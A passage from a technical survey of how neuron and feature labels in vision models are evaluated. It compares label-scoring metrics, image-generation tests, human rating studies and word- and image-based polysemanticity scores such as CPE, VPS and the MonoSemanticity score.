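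A sound metric should give the damaged vector a lower score. The researchers counted any drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a mild requirement. They tested metrics on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly. To pass, a metric's score had to drop for more than 90% of units in every case.

They also compared the metrics on units with known concepts, such as output units and the concept units of CBMs. They scored every unit against every concept on a list and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. A perfect result is 1, and guessing gives roughly 0.

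The table includes some further metrics. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off for the concept's presence changes. MAD is the unit's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on the rest. What earlier sections call AUC, the chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than one without it, is "inverse AUC" in NeuronEval. The two middle columns show the share of real units for which the score dropped:

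| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
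| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |

Of the 18 metrics in the study, only the first five in the table passed. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order because F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), so their last scores are identical. WPMI, the family of scores that CLIP-Dissect uses, passed with some settings and failed with others.

Recall's 0% result matters most in practice, because researchers measure recall when they show people a unit's top images and ask whether the label fits. Such studies are popular because they take less work, since nobody has to look at images that leave the unit inactive. But a rater who sees ten pictures of dogs will accept "animal" as readily as "dog".

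Because real mistakes may not be random, the researchers repeated the extra-labels check with actual broader categories instead of random additions. The results were nearly the same.

A metric can pass the checks and still be unreliable. Cosine similarity, for example, is sensitive to a unit's average activation. Suppose the pet unit's activations are 1 for pets and 0 otherwise. Its cosine similarity is then 1 for "pet" and 0.71 for "animal". Adding 10 to every activation doesn't change what the unit distinguishes, but it lowers the score for "pet" to 0.74 and raises the score for "animal" to 0.999. Correlation isn't affected because it subtracts the averages first.

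The comparison on known concepts is also weaker evidence than the checks, because hidden units may behave differently from output units. Precision probably scored a respectable 0.804 because most concepts on a list are unrelated to a given unit and are easy to reject with this metric. Metrics that use the full range of activations did somewhat better overall than those that need a cut-off. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that a cut-off discards information and that no single cut-off suits every unit.

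### Why rare concepts cause trouble

In the simulations, metrics other than recall failed the extra-labels check only when the concept appeared in 10% or fewer of the images.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 images, 100 contain a concept, and a unit is active on exactly those 100. The correct label scores 1 on every metric below. An overly narrow label covers only 50 of those 100 images, and an overly broad one covers all 100 plus 100 others.

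| Metric | Too narrow | Too broad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because nearly all images lack the concept and don't activate the unit, and each of these counts as a correct prediction. If the concept appeared in 20% of the images, the same mistakes would lower accuracy to 0.9 and 0.8. Inverse AUC hardly changes for the narrow label because the 50 overlooked images are outnumbered by almost 100,000 others. IoU excludes images that lack both the concept and the activation, so the concept's rarity doesn't affect it.

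This is a practical problem for SAEs because each feature is active on few inputs. A metric that works only for common concepts will fail on many of the units researchers most want to label.

To save money, some studies of language models compute correlation on a sample in which half the inputs come from the unit's strongest activations and half are random. This has a similar effect. In the extra-labels check, with 25 inputs of each kind, the score dropped for only 60% of real units, although ordinary correlation passes the check easily. In the example above, the broad label is wrong about one image in a thousand, so 25 random images will almost never include one of its mistakes. The score is then close to recall, which explains why Huang and colleagues found that labels with very high correlations on such samples could have low F1 scores. The method is sound if researchers weight each input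 to undo the oversampling.

### Testing a label on pictures made for it

Another way to test a label is to start from its words and obtain new pictures of what they describe. In 2024, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, in *CoSy*, proposed a standard version of this test:

1. Use the label as a prompt for an image generator and produce a set of pictures.
2. Run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the unit's activations.
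3. Compare the two groups of activations by inverse AUC and by MAD, which they divide by the standard deviation of the control activations.

The test works for labels in any wording and needs no annotated examples of the concept. Kopf and colleagues checked it on 50 output units in each of four ImageNet networks. The AUC averaged 0.98 to 0.99 with the true class names and 0.44 to 0.49 with random class names. Generated pictures of a unit's own class activated it slightly more than real ones did, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. The prompt used to generate the pictures makes some difference. Requests for close-ups suit collections of objects, and "photo of" suits scenes.

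These results show that the test can tell a right label from an unrelated one, but they don't show that it can tell a right label from one that is too narrow. Generated pictures of dogs would activate the pet unit just as reliably as pictures of assorted pets, so "dog" would score about as well as "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues trace the problem to the concept vector. It has a 1 for every picture generated from the label and a 0 for every control photograph, even though some of those photographs contain the concept. These incorrect 0s are in effect missing labels. A metric that penalised missing labels would give good descriptions low scores, so researchers who use generated pictures choose metrics that don't. But those metrics also fail to penalise labels that really are too narrow. The AUC scores for LINE and for steering in the previous section have the same weakness.

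Generated pictures can still be useful in a test that combines them with a second measure. Huang and colleagues, working on language models, measured precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combined the two into an F1 score. For vision, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining precision on generated pictures with the usual human judgement of top-activating images. Researchers could also use another model to estimate whether each control photograph contains the concept, instead of assuming that it doesn't.

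### Three labels for one unit

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, tested labels on images from a web search instead of generated ones. Their results show the effect of checking that a unit responds to its label without also checking for false alarms, which are activations on images without the labelled concept.

They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, including kitchens, streets and dining rooms, and labelled the 64 units of one late layer by three methods. The first was CLIP-Dissect. In the second, GPT-4 compared lists of the objects in images that strongly activated a unit with lists from images that barely activated it. The third, concept induction, uses formal logic to search about two million categories from Wikipedia for one that covers the activating images and excludes the others.

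For each label, they downloaded up to 200 pictures from Google Images and called the label confirmed if at least 80% of those pictures activated the unit, regardless of how the unit responded to pictures for other labels. In NeuronEval's terms, this is a cut-off on precision.

Unit 18 received a different label from each method, and the researchers confirmed all three:

| Method | Label for unit 18 | Label's own pictures that activated it | Other pictures that activated it |
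| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-Dissect | dining | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4 | outdoor scenery | 92.1% | 73.9% |
| Concept induction | slope | 92.1% | 69.9% |

A unit that responds to about three pictures in four will come close to the 80% mark for almost any label. If one picture in twenty shows dining, then at the rates in the table, only about 6% of the pictures that activate the unit would show dining. Someone who expected a unit labelled "dining" to stay inactive on other scenes would be wrong about most of them.

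Dalal and colleagues then ran a statistical test on pictures they had held back, comparing how strongly a unit activated on a label's own pictures and on the others. All three labels for unit 18 passed this test too. For "dining", the average activation was 3.01 on its own pictures and 1.85 on the rest. The unit does respond more strongly to dining scenes, but that is a much weaker claim than the label implies.

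Some of the 74% are not real false alarms. The other pictures included results for "restaurants" and "room", and many of those must show people eating or a table laid for dinner. A search engine also returns pictures that don't match the query. Still, other units in the same network had far fewer apparent false alarms. For example, 88.5% of pictures for "open fireplace, coffee table" activated unit 41, compared with 16.4% of other pictures. Reporting both percentages is enough to distinguish this unit from unit 18.

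### What people find when they check the full range

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, no human study before *Beyond Top Activations* had used a metric that passes both checks. The obstacle was cost, since correlation requires a judgement about the concept for every probing image, which comes to about $600 per label for the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. *Beyond Top Activations* describes two ways of cutting this cost and uses them to compare five labelling methods.

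The first reduction in labelling work comes from choosing which images people see. An ImageNet class has 50 images in the validation set, so a random sample of 180 would contain none of these images about five times in six, making the correlation impossible to estimate. The researchers instead sample an image more often if its activation and its concept score are both far from average, since such images contribute most to the correlation. They don't have the human concept scores in advance, so they use SigLIP's estimates to choose images. As a safeguard, they draw a fifth of the sample uniformly at random from all images. They then weight each image to correct for how likely it was to be chosen. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

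The second saving deals with mistakes by raters, who gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, wrong "yes" answers can easily outnumber right ones. Bayes' rule combines the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present:

P(present | ratings) = P(ratings | present) P(present) / P(ratings)

If the prior probability that an image contains the concept is 5% and two of three raters say yes, the probability rises to only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three yeses raise it to 66%. The prior can instead come from SigLIP, and if that prior is 90%, two yeses out of three raise the probability to 97%.

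Together the two techniques cut the cost about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160 for the whole study. It covered 100 units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. For each unit and label, three raters judged each of 180 images. The five methods were those that had scored best when SigLIP alone supplied the concept vectors. The weighted sums of Oikarinen and Weng could use only one concept here, to put them on equal terms with the others. With SigLIP's estimates as the prior, the average correlations were:

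| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, one concept | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.113 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

These scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the ratings and from units that no single concept could describe. Despite the low averages, some labels were good. A few ViT units scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats.

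The two methods built on language models came last, although they can write the most detailed descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of the study. These methods focus on the strongest activations, so their labels are too narrow for the rest of the range, and their quality varies more from unit to unit. MAIA wrote the best label for some units but failed on others, and it cost about $65 per hundred ResNet-50 units. The researchers think such methods might do better on SAE features, which strong activations may describe more fully.

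The weighted sums scored highest, but the test may favour them. They are the only one of the five methods fitted to the whole activation range, which is also what correlation measures. More importantly, SigLIP was used in choosing their labels, selecting the images and correcting the raters' judgements. If SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in an image, the same error can affect both the label and the test.

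The researchers also reported results with the same 5% prior for every image, which removes SigLIP's influence on how they combined the ratings. Weighted sums still came first, but their score on ViT-B/16 fell from 0.245 to 0.102. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.093, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. On ResNet-50, weighted sums scored 0.126 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.102, a difference just short of significance. Weighted sums are therefore probably the best of the five methods, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

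The ranking of the bottom three methods is less certain. In the earlier version, which used 90 images and two raters per label, weighted sums and CLIP-Dissect again came first and second, but the other three methods were nearly tied, with averages between 0.120 and 0.125.

SigLIP alone was a reasonable substitute for researchers who can't afford human raters, with an error about 15% higher than that of the human study. That figure comes from ten ResNet-50 units labelled with ImageNet categories, the kind of everyday objects SigLIP should recognise well. SigLIP may be less accurate on skin lesions or satellite images.

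### What the guarantees cover

A label could still score well on one probing set by chance. The sampling bound of Yan and colleagues, introduced earlier for IoU, limits how far a measured score can be from the true one. It holds for all concepts on the list at once, so it also limits the error from choosing the label with the highest measured score. If every measured score is within r of its true value, the chosen label's true score is at most 2r below the best true score on the list, because its measured score may be up to r too high and the best label's up to r too low. In the earlier example with 10,000 images that activate the unit or contain the concept, the chosen label could therefore fall short by up to 0.046.

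The risk that some wrong concept fits by chance grows only slowly with the length of the list, because the bound depends on the logarithm of that length. With 100 relevant images, going from 1,000 to 20,000 concepts raises r from 0.23 to 0.26.

The bounds also differ between metrics. For accuracy, the earlier formula uses the total number of probing images, n, instead of the usually much smaller number of relevant ones. For inverse AUC, it uses ρ(1 − ρ)n, where ρ is now the share of images that contain the concept. If that share is one in a thousand, the possible error is about 32 times larger than for accuracy. Accuracy also converged to its true value fastest in simulations by Yan and colleagues.

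Researchers can estimate accuracy precisely for rare concepts because it barely depends on the label, so this precision is no reason to prefer it. In the example with 100,000 images, a label for something that appears in none of them would have an accuracy of 99.9%. Accuracy fails both of NeuronEval's checks for the same reason. Yan and colleagues have no formula for r for correlation, the metric that did best in those checks. Their experiments suggest that its error, like the errors of the other metrics, is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images.

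The second guarantee concerns the set of labels a unit receives when the analysis is repeated on resampled images. The size of this set is a more practical measure of the remaining uncertainty than the earlier figures for how often a unit kept its most common label. With CLIP-Dissect, covering 90% of runs took an average of 3.1 labels per unit for ResNet-50, 5.9 for ViT-B/16 and 5.6 for ConvNeXt-Base. With Network Dissection, it took 2.1, 1.3 and 7.0 respectively. Resampling requires relatively little extra computation because the images only have to pass through the networks once. A hundred runs of CLIP-Dissect added about 30% to the computing time with Broden's concepts, but more than doubled it with 20,000 words.

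The proof that such a set probably contains the right concept depends on the margin Δ by which that concept beats the others, and a smaller margin requires more images. For IoU with 1,000 concepts, keeping the chance of a wrong label in a single run below 5% takes

m = 2 ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / Δ²

images that activate the unit or contain the concept. That is about 2,100 images if the right concept leads by 0.1, and about 53,000 if it leads by 0.02, more than the whole ImageNet validation set. Near-synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" will often be closer than that. The proof also treats the runs as independent trials, although all of them resample the same images. If the original collection happens to favour a wrong concept, that concept gains an advantage in every run, and the labels will agree with each other for the wrong reason.

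Both guarantees assume the concept vector is correct. If CLIP supplies it and can't recognise a blue-white veil, more images will only give a more certain answer about what CLIP identifies as a veil. Being close to the best label on the list also doesn't help if all the labels on it are poor.

The images must also be independent draws from the population that the label is supposed to cover. Yan and colleagues' motivating example is a chest X-ray model with a unit that appears to represent lung opacity, a sign of pneumonia, but actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its films. If almost all the films of opaque lungs in the collection come from that hospital, and few of its other films are included, the label "lung opacity" will score well. Collecting more films in the same way will tighten the bound and make the label more stable without revealing the mistake, but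 adding a few films from another hospital could reveal it.

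## Measuring polysemanticity through words and through images

A label can fit a unit perfectly even when the unit is polysemantic (has several meanings). For example, "cat OR car" fits a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers have therefore designed separate scores for polysemanticity. Some have a model describe the images that activate a unit most, then measure how varied the words are. Others measure how similar the images themselves are.

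### Counting words

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, proposed Concept Polysemanticity Entropy (CPE). For one channel of a network, the calculation has five steps:

1. Collect the 15 image patches that best represent the channel.
2. Give all 15 to a VLM, GPT-4o, and prompt it for three words per patch. The prompt lists 13 kinds of thing to name, including objects, scenes, colours, textures and positions. It asks the VLM to look first for things that at least five patches share, and to fill any remaining places with something specific to the patch.
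3. Merge words that mean the same, such as "barrier" and "fence", using a language model that judges whether one phrase implies another.
4. If fewer than 15 different words remain, add padding words, each with a count of one, until there are 15.
5. Turn the counts into probabilities and compute their entropy, divided by the largest value it could have.

In symbols,

pᵢ = nᵢ / (45 + k)

CPE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log W

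where nᵢ is the number of times word i occurs, k is the number of padding words, and W is the number of different words including padding. Entropy measures how evenly the counts are spread. It is low if a few words account for most of them and reaches its maximum if every word is equally common. A high CPE is supposed to mean that the unit is polysemantic.

The padding step fixes a flaw in an earlier version of the score. If all 15 patches get the same three words, each word has a probability of 1/3. That is the most even distribution possible for three words, so the earlier version gives the maximum score of 1 to a unit that is as consistent as possible. Padding adds 12 words to the three real ones. Each real word then has a probability of 15/57 and each padding word 1/57, which gives a CPE of about 0.70.

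That is lower than 1 but still far from zero. The paper doesn't report this figure. It follows from the formula by arithmetic, as do the others in this table:

| What the VLM writes for the 15 patches | CPE |
| --- | --- |
| Words that all merge into one | 0.43 |
| The same three words for every patch | 0.70 |
| "Cat", "fur", "whiskers" for 8 patches; "car", "wheel", "metal" for 7 | 0.85 |
| "Dog" for every patch, plus two words that occur nowhere else | 0.85 |
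| 45 different words | 1 |

The formula can't produce a value below 0.43, which fits the range of roughly 0.5 to 1 that Yu and colleagues observed. A reader who expects a scale from 0 to 1 may therefore mistake a CPE of 0.7 for strong polysemanticity, although a perfectly consistent unit can have that score.

A more serious problem is that CPE gives the same score, 0.85, to a unit with two clear meanings and to a unit that responds only to dogs but whose pictures differ in breed, colour and background. It can't distinguish them because it pools the words from all the patches without recording which ones occurred together. "Cat" and "fur" on the same patch are two aspects of one thing, while "cat" and "car" on different patches suggest two meanings. The prompt makes the dog case less likely by asking for shared words first, but it still requires three words per patch, and the dogs may have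 only one thing in common.

The same problem affects the paper's count of meanings. After merging, Yu and colleagues found an average of 12.7 different words per channel in the last of the four stages of ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, and 18.3 in the third. They treat these words as separate concepts that the channel combines. But one of their examples, a channel with a CPE of 0.81, mostly received words like "shark", "water" and "blue", which could all describe a single photograph.

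To check CPE against human judgement, the researchers had three people compare the polysemanticity of the two channels in each of 300 pairs. CPE agreed with the people on 75% of the pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. However, the raters' instructions repeated the VLM's 13 kinds of concept and its five-patch rule, and told the raters to compare how many concepts each set of patches had in common. The study shows that CPE orders channels much as people do when they count the same things. It is weaker evidence that this count measures polysemanticity, since 15 photographs of sharks share many concepts even though they all show the same kind of animal.

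CPE also depends on how researchers choose the patches. Yu and colleagues mainly ranked them by relevance, an estimate of how much a patch contributes to the network's output through the channel. Ranked this way, the patches gave deeper versions of ResNet a higher CPE, and they concluded that more complex networks are harder to interpret. When they ranked patches by activation instead, CPE fell as the networks became deeper. Yu and colleagues prefer relevance because earlier work found it more faithful, but their conclusion about depth needs support from another score.

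CPE also depends on the probing images. A ResNet-50 trained as part of CLIP had a higher CPE than one trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest this is partly because they took all the patches from ImageNet, which differs from CLIP's training data.

### Two other ways to use words

The Polysemanticity Index, a score from 2025, uses words only after dividing a neuron's top images into clusters. It multiplies three terms: how well separated the clusters are, how well they match labelled categories, and how distinct their meanings are according to CLIP's text embeddings. Each term is null-calibrated, meaning it counts only to the extent that it exceeds the level expected by chance.

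This avoids the confusion between "cat" with "fur" and "cat" with "car", because the words describe whole clusters. Calibration also matters, since a clustering program can be made to divide any set of images into groups. But because the three terms are multiplied, a neuron needs a high value on all of them, so the index detects several meanings only if they have different names. If a neuron's images form two visually distinct clusters to which CLIP assigns nearly the same words, the text term will be close to zero, and so will the index.

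Gentile and colleagues described directions in CLIP's attention heads as weighted sums of texts, then had a language model rate how well the texts in each list belong together. For example, "winter buds" and "barren trees in winter" belong together better than texts about cats and cars. The language model needs no images, so the method takes little compute, but the rating applies directly only to the list, not to the direction. The algorithm that produces the lists gives a bonus to similar texts, so a list can be more coherent than the direction it describes.

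### Comparing the images themselves

Image-based scores use an encoder, such as CLIP or DINOv2, to turn each of a unit's top images into an embedding. If the embeddings are similar, the images presumably show the same thing. Dreyer and colleagues define two such scores for SemanticLens. The first, clarity, is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of a unit's top images. For the second, called polysemanticity, a program divides the embeddings into two clusters, adds up the embeddings in each cluster to get the vectors c₁ and c₂, and computes

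polysemanticity = 1 − cos(c₁, c₂)

Suppose the cat-or-car unit has 15 top images of cats and 15 of cars, and the encoder assigns a similarity of 1 to any two images of the same kind and 0 to a cat and a car. Of the 435 pairs, 210 match, so clarity is 0.48. The cat and car clusters have a similarity of 0, so polysemanticity is 1.

The two scores can disagree. With 29 cats and one car, clarity would rise to 0.93, but polysemanticity would still be 1 if the program put the car in its own cluster, because the formula ignores cluster size. Clarity also has a limitation: Dreyer and colleagues point out that it is low for abstract concepts, whose examples can look unrelated at first glance. A unit that responds to anything striped might get a low clarity score because its images show zebras, shirts and deckchairs, even though it has one meaning.

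In studies with more than 218 online participants, these scores and a related score for the similarity of two units correlated with human judgement at above 0.74. The researchers also tried defining polysemanticity as the increase in clarity when the images are split into clusters, but this matched the participants' judgements less well.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid having to decide how many top images to use. Their MonoSemanticity score includes every probing image and weights each pair by how strongly both images activate the unit:

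MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of images n and m, aₙ is the unit's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the sums cover all pairs of different images. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That could not produce the scores near 1 that it reports for sparse features, so the version above, which matches the paper's description of a weighted average, is presumably the one they used.)

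With DINOv2 as the encoder, neurons in CLIP's image encoder scored about 0.01 on average. SAE features from the last layer averaged between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the SAE, and the best features in the widest SAEs reached 1.00. The improvement did not depend on having more units, since about 90% of the features scored higher than the neurons even in an SAE with no more features than the layer had neurons.

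Practically every ordinary neuron in a layer received the same low score. The average was 0.0135 in every layer tested, and the standard deviation was between 0.0002 and 0.0004. This is probably because ordinary neurons are active to some degree on nearly all images. After rescaling, thousands of unremarkable images have moderate weights and together outweigh the few that activate the neuron strongly, so the score is close to the average similarity between any two images in the collection. A neuron whose top images all showed dogs could still score 0.01. Part of the gap between neurons and SAE features may therefore come from how often they are active rather than how many meanings they have.

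Pach and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 pairs of units. Raters saw the top 16 images for each unit and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three raters agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was at least 94% when the two scores differed by more than 0.6 but only 56% when they differed by less than 0.1, so small differences in the score are weak evidence that people would judge one unit more focused than the other.

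The raters were asked about similarity, which is what the score measures, but similarity isn't the same as having one meaning. In a further experiment, the researchers trained an SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with its features in five nested groups that ran broadly from general to specific. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. A feature for birds in general will tend to score lower than one for a single species, because birds of different species look less alike, even if neither feature is polysemantic.

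### Looking for clusters

The Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS) in *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) is meant to detect separate groups of images rather than low similarity in general. For each unit, the method takes the 15 images with the highest activations and computes an attribution map for each, showing which regions contributed to the activation. It averages DINOv2 embeddings over those regions to reduce the influence of the background. It then divides the 15 embeddings into clusters, trying every number of clusters from two to six, rejects any division with too small a cluster, and calculates a silhouette score for each division.

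For a single embedding, the silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette of a division is the average over all embeddings. It approaches 1 if the clusters are tight and far apart, and is near 0 if they run into each other. The program keeps the best silhouette for each unit, and VPS is the share of a model's units for which this exceeds a threshold τ.

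Requiring a minimum cluster size solves the problem of the one stray car. The score should also be fairer to broad concepts, since birds of many species may form one loose cloud rather than separate clusters. But 15 unrelated images may not form clusters either. VPS counts any unit below the threshold as monosemantic, even if its top images have nothing in common.

Alshami and colleagues also report semantic coherence, an average similarity much like clarity but based on the attributed regions. Reading the two scores together reduces the risk of mistaking an incoherent unit for a monosemantic one. These are their results for five CBMs on 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, with τ = 0.10:

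| Model | Units counted as polysemantic (VPS) | Semantic coherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFM | 33.1% | 0.267 |
| D-CBM | 38.1% | 0.194 |
| MSAE | 39.5% | 0.349 |
| DN-CBM | 61.7% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65.2% | 0.160 |

CFM, MSAE and DN-CBM use SAEs. D-CBM gets its concepts by clustering image segments, and SALF-CBM builds its own with the help of CLIP. D-CBM comes second on VPS, but its coherence is close to that of DN-CBM, which comes fourth. Some of D-CBM's units may respond to images too varied to form clusters, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two scores use different numbers of images per unit.

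The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. The researchers found that all the models looked largely monosemantic at stricter thresholds. A silhouette of 0.10 is weak evidence of separate clusters, and choosing the best of up to five divisions will raise the silhouette even for a single cloud of points. Unlike the Polysemanticity Index, VPS is not calibrated against chance. It is therefore better suited to ranking models than to estimating how many of their units are polysemantic.

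### The encoder's geometry

One objection to all these image-based scores is that they depend on the geometry of the encoder's embedding space. Some of these spaces are anisotropic, meaning that all images lie in a narrow region and even unrelated ones have a high cosine similarity. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found an average similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 for DINOv3. The MonoSemanticity scores they computed with these encoders were also highest for CLIP and lowest for DINOv3.

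The encoder's similarity scores can make the cat-or-car unit look much more coherent without any change in the unit itself. With a similarity of 0 between cats and cars, its clarity was 0.48 and its polysemanticity 1. If the encoder gives cats and cars a similarity of 0.5, as CLIP might, the same images yield a clarity of 0.74 and a polysemanticity of 0.5.

Results from Pach and colleagues show the same shift. When they used CLIP instead of DINOv2 as the encoder, the average score of ordinary neurons rose from about 0.01 to 0.48. But the change hardly affected which of two units scored higher. In the user study, raters agreed with the CLIP-based scores about as often as with the DINOv2-based ones. If an encoder raises all similarities by a similar amount, comparisons between units remain valid as long as researchers use the same encoder throughout. The objection therefore applies most strongly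 to comparing scores from different encoders, or to calling a single score high or low without knowing how unrelated images would score.

Changing the encoder can also change the ranking. Alshami and colleagues recomputed VPS with a version of CLIP and with an earlier version of DINO. CFM and MSAE still had the fewest polysemantic units on all three datasets at the two lowest thresholds, but some models changed places at higher thresholds. No correction for average similarity would remove differences in how encoders group images. A unit that responds to mops and to the mop-like Komondor dog might be scored as monosemantic with an encoder that groups images by texture, but as polysemantic with one that groups them by kind of object.

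Filus and Pokuciński respond to the objection with a score that needs no outside encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score describes each image by the set of SAE features that are active on it. A feature counts as active if its activation exceeds its average on the training images. The similarity of two images is the IoU of their sets of active features. If one image activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 1, 2 and 5, they share two of five features, so their similarity is 0.4. A feature's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described similarity in terms of shared and distinctive features.

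The idea is that a feature with one meaning tends to occur in a consistent context. A feature for bird wings will often be active together with features for beaks and feathers, while a feature that responds to both wings and pianos will be active with a more varied set of features.

The researchers trained 18 SAEs on each of three models. For DINOv3, whose space is the least anisotropic, the new Tversky score and the MonoSemanticity score had a correlation above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 SAEs. Agreement varied more for CLIP. In one disagreement, a DINOv3 feature that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had a Tversky score of 0.05, but its MonoSemanticity score was higher than that of a feature with a narrower mixture of islands and musical instruments. The three models also differed less on the Tversky score, as one would expect if anisotropy had inflated the earlier results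 for CLIP.

The Tversky score doesn't use an outside encoder, but it still depends on the geometry of embeddings. The SAE learned its features from the embeddings of CLIP, BLIP2 or DINOv3, so their geometry influences which features exist and which are active together. The score also depends on the SAE's other features. If a wider SAE splits "feather" into ten kinds of feather, two bird pictures may share fewer features, and the wing feature's score will fall although that feature hasn't changed. A feature for something that occurs in many settings, such as the colour red, will also tend to score low. The researchers compared the score with other automatic measures and with example images, but not with ratings from people.

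### Opposite rankings from words and images

CBM-Bench provides the most direct comparison between a word-based and an image-based score. Alshami and colleagues applied CPE and VPS to the five CBMs in the table above, using three datasets with annotated bird attributes or object parts. CPE was very high for all five models. CFM and MSAE ranked among the most polysemantic by CPE but among the least polysemantic by VPS.

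The researchers favour VPS over CPE. They argue that the CPE results contradict the user studies that accompanied these models, and they show several units whose top images look consistent. They blame CPE's dependence on language, which can miss fine visual distinctions, and its dependence on masks to hide the parts of an image that did not contribute to the activation. The placement of a mask's edge is arbitrary, and a badly cut fragment is hard for a VLM to name.

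The way CPE is calculated suggests another possible reason why every model scored so high. The original method gives the VLM all 15 patches together and prompts it to repeat words across them. According to CBM-Bench, the VLM describes each masked image with short phrases, which are merged afterwards. If the VLM did not see the images together, it had less reason to choose the same words, so consistent units would tend to resemble the dog example, with one shared word and many others that occur only once. This would be a fault in how CPE was applied rather than in the idea of using words.

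When Wittenmayer and colleagues introduced CFM, they reported an average CPE of 0.814 for its features and 0.926 for ordinary neurons. A unit with the same three words for every patch gets 0.70, so the difference is about half of the possible improvement. CPE therefore favoured CFM in this earlier comparison, although it counted against CFM in the comparison with other CBMs. CFM could be less polysemantic than ordinary neurons and more polysemantic than other CBMs, but differences in prompts, masks and images could also explain the results.

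Agreement with expectations is weak support for VPS. Alshami and colleagues introduced it because CPE's results conflicted with what they expected of these models, so they would presumably not have been satisfied with a score that gave the same ranking. Two of them, Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer, also co-authored CFM. Independent evidence has to come from people who judge the units without knowing the scores.

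The researchers did run such a study. They had 45 participants judge 60 units from highlighted image regions, and the participants agreed with each other fairly well (Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.698). The rank correlations with the participants' judgements were as follows:

| Score | Correlation | Printed p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VPS | 0.513 | 0.023 |
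| CPE | 0.175 | 0.002 |

VPS has the larger correlation, but the two p-values can't come from samples of the same size, because the larger correlation would then have the smaller p-value. By the usual formula, the p-value for VPS corresponds to about 20 data points and the one for CPE to about 300. If both correlations had used all 60 units, the p-value for VPS would be below 0.001, and the one for CPE would be about 0.18, which is not significant.

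VPS probably follows human judgement more closely than CPE, but the sample is too small to be sure. With only 20 data points, VPS's correlation of 0.513 is compatible with true values between roughly 0.1 and 0.8, a range that includes CPE's 0.175. The researchers also state that the p-values do not establish a significant difference between the two correlations.

It also casts doubt on the 75% agreement that Yu and colleagues reported for CPE. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation can be converted into the approximate percentage of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. A correlation of 0.175 corresponds to about 56% of pairs, and 0.513 to about 68%. CPE's agreement with people fell from 75% to little better than chance when the raters' instructions were no longer modelled on its prompt. The models and images also differed, so the instructions may not be the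 only cause.

The MonoSemanticity score's 79% isn't directly comparable with these percentages either, because Pach and colleagues deliberately included many pairs with large differences in the score, which are easier to order correctly. To find out which score best follows human judgement, researchers would need to apply all the scores to the same units and ask raters the same question. The MonoSemanticity study is a good starting point, because Pach and colleagues planned to release the 1,000 pairs, the raters' choices and the units' activations for such comparisons.

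### A good description is not a single meaning

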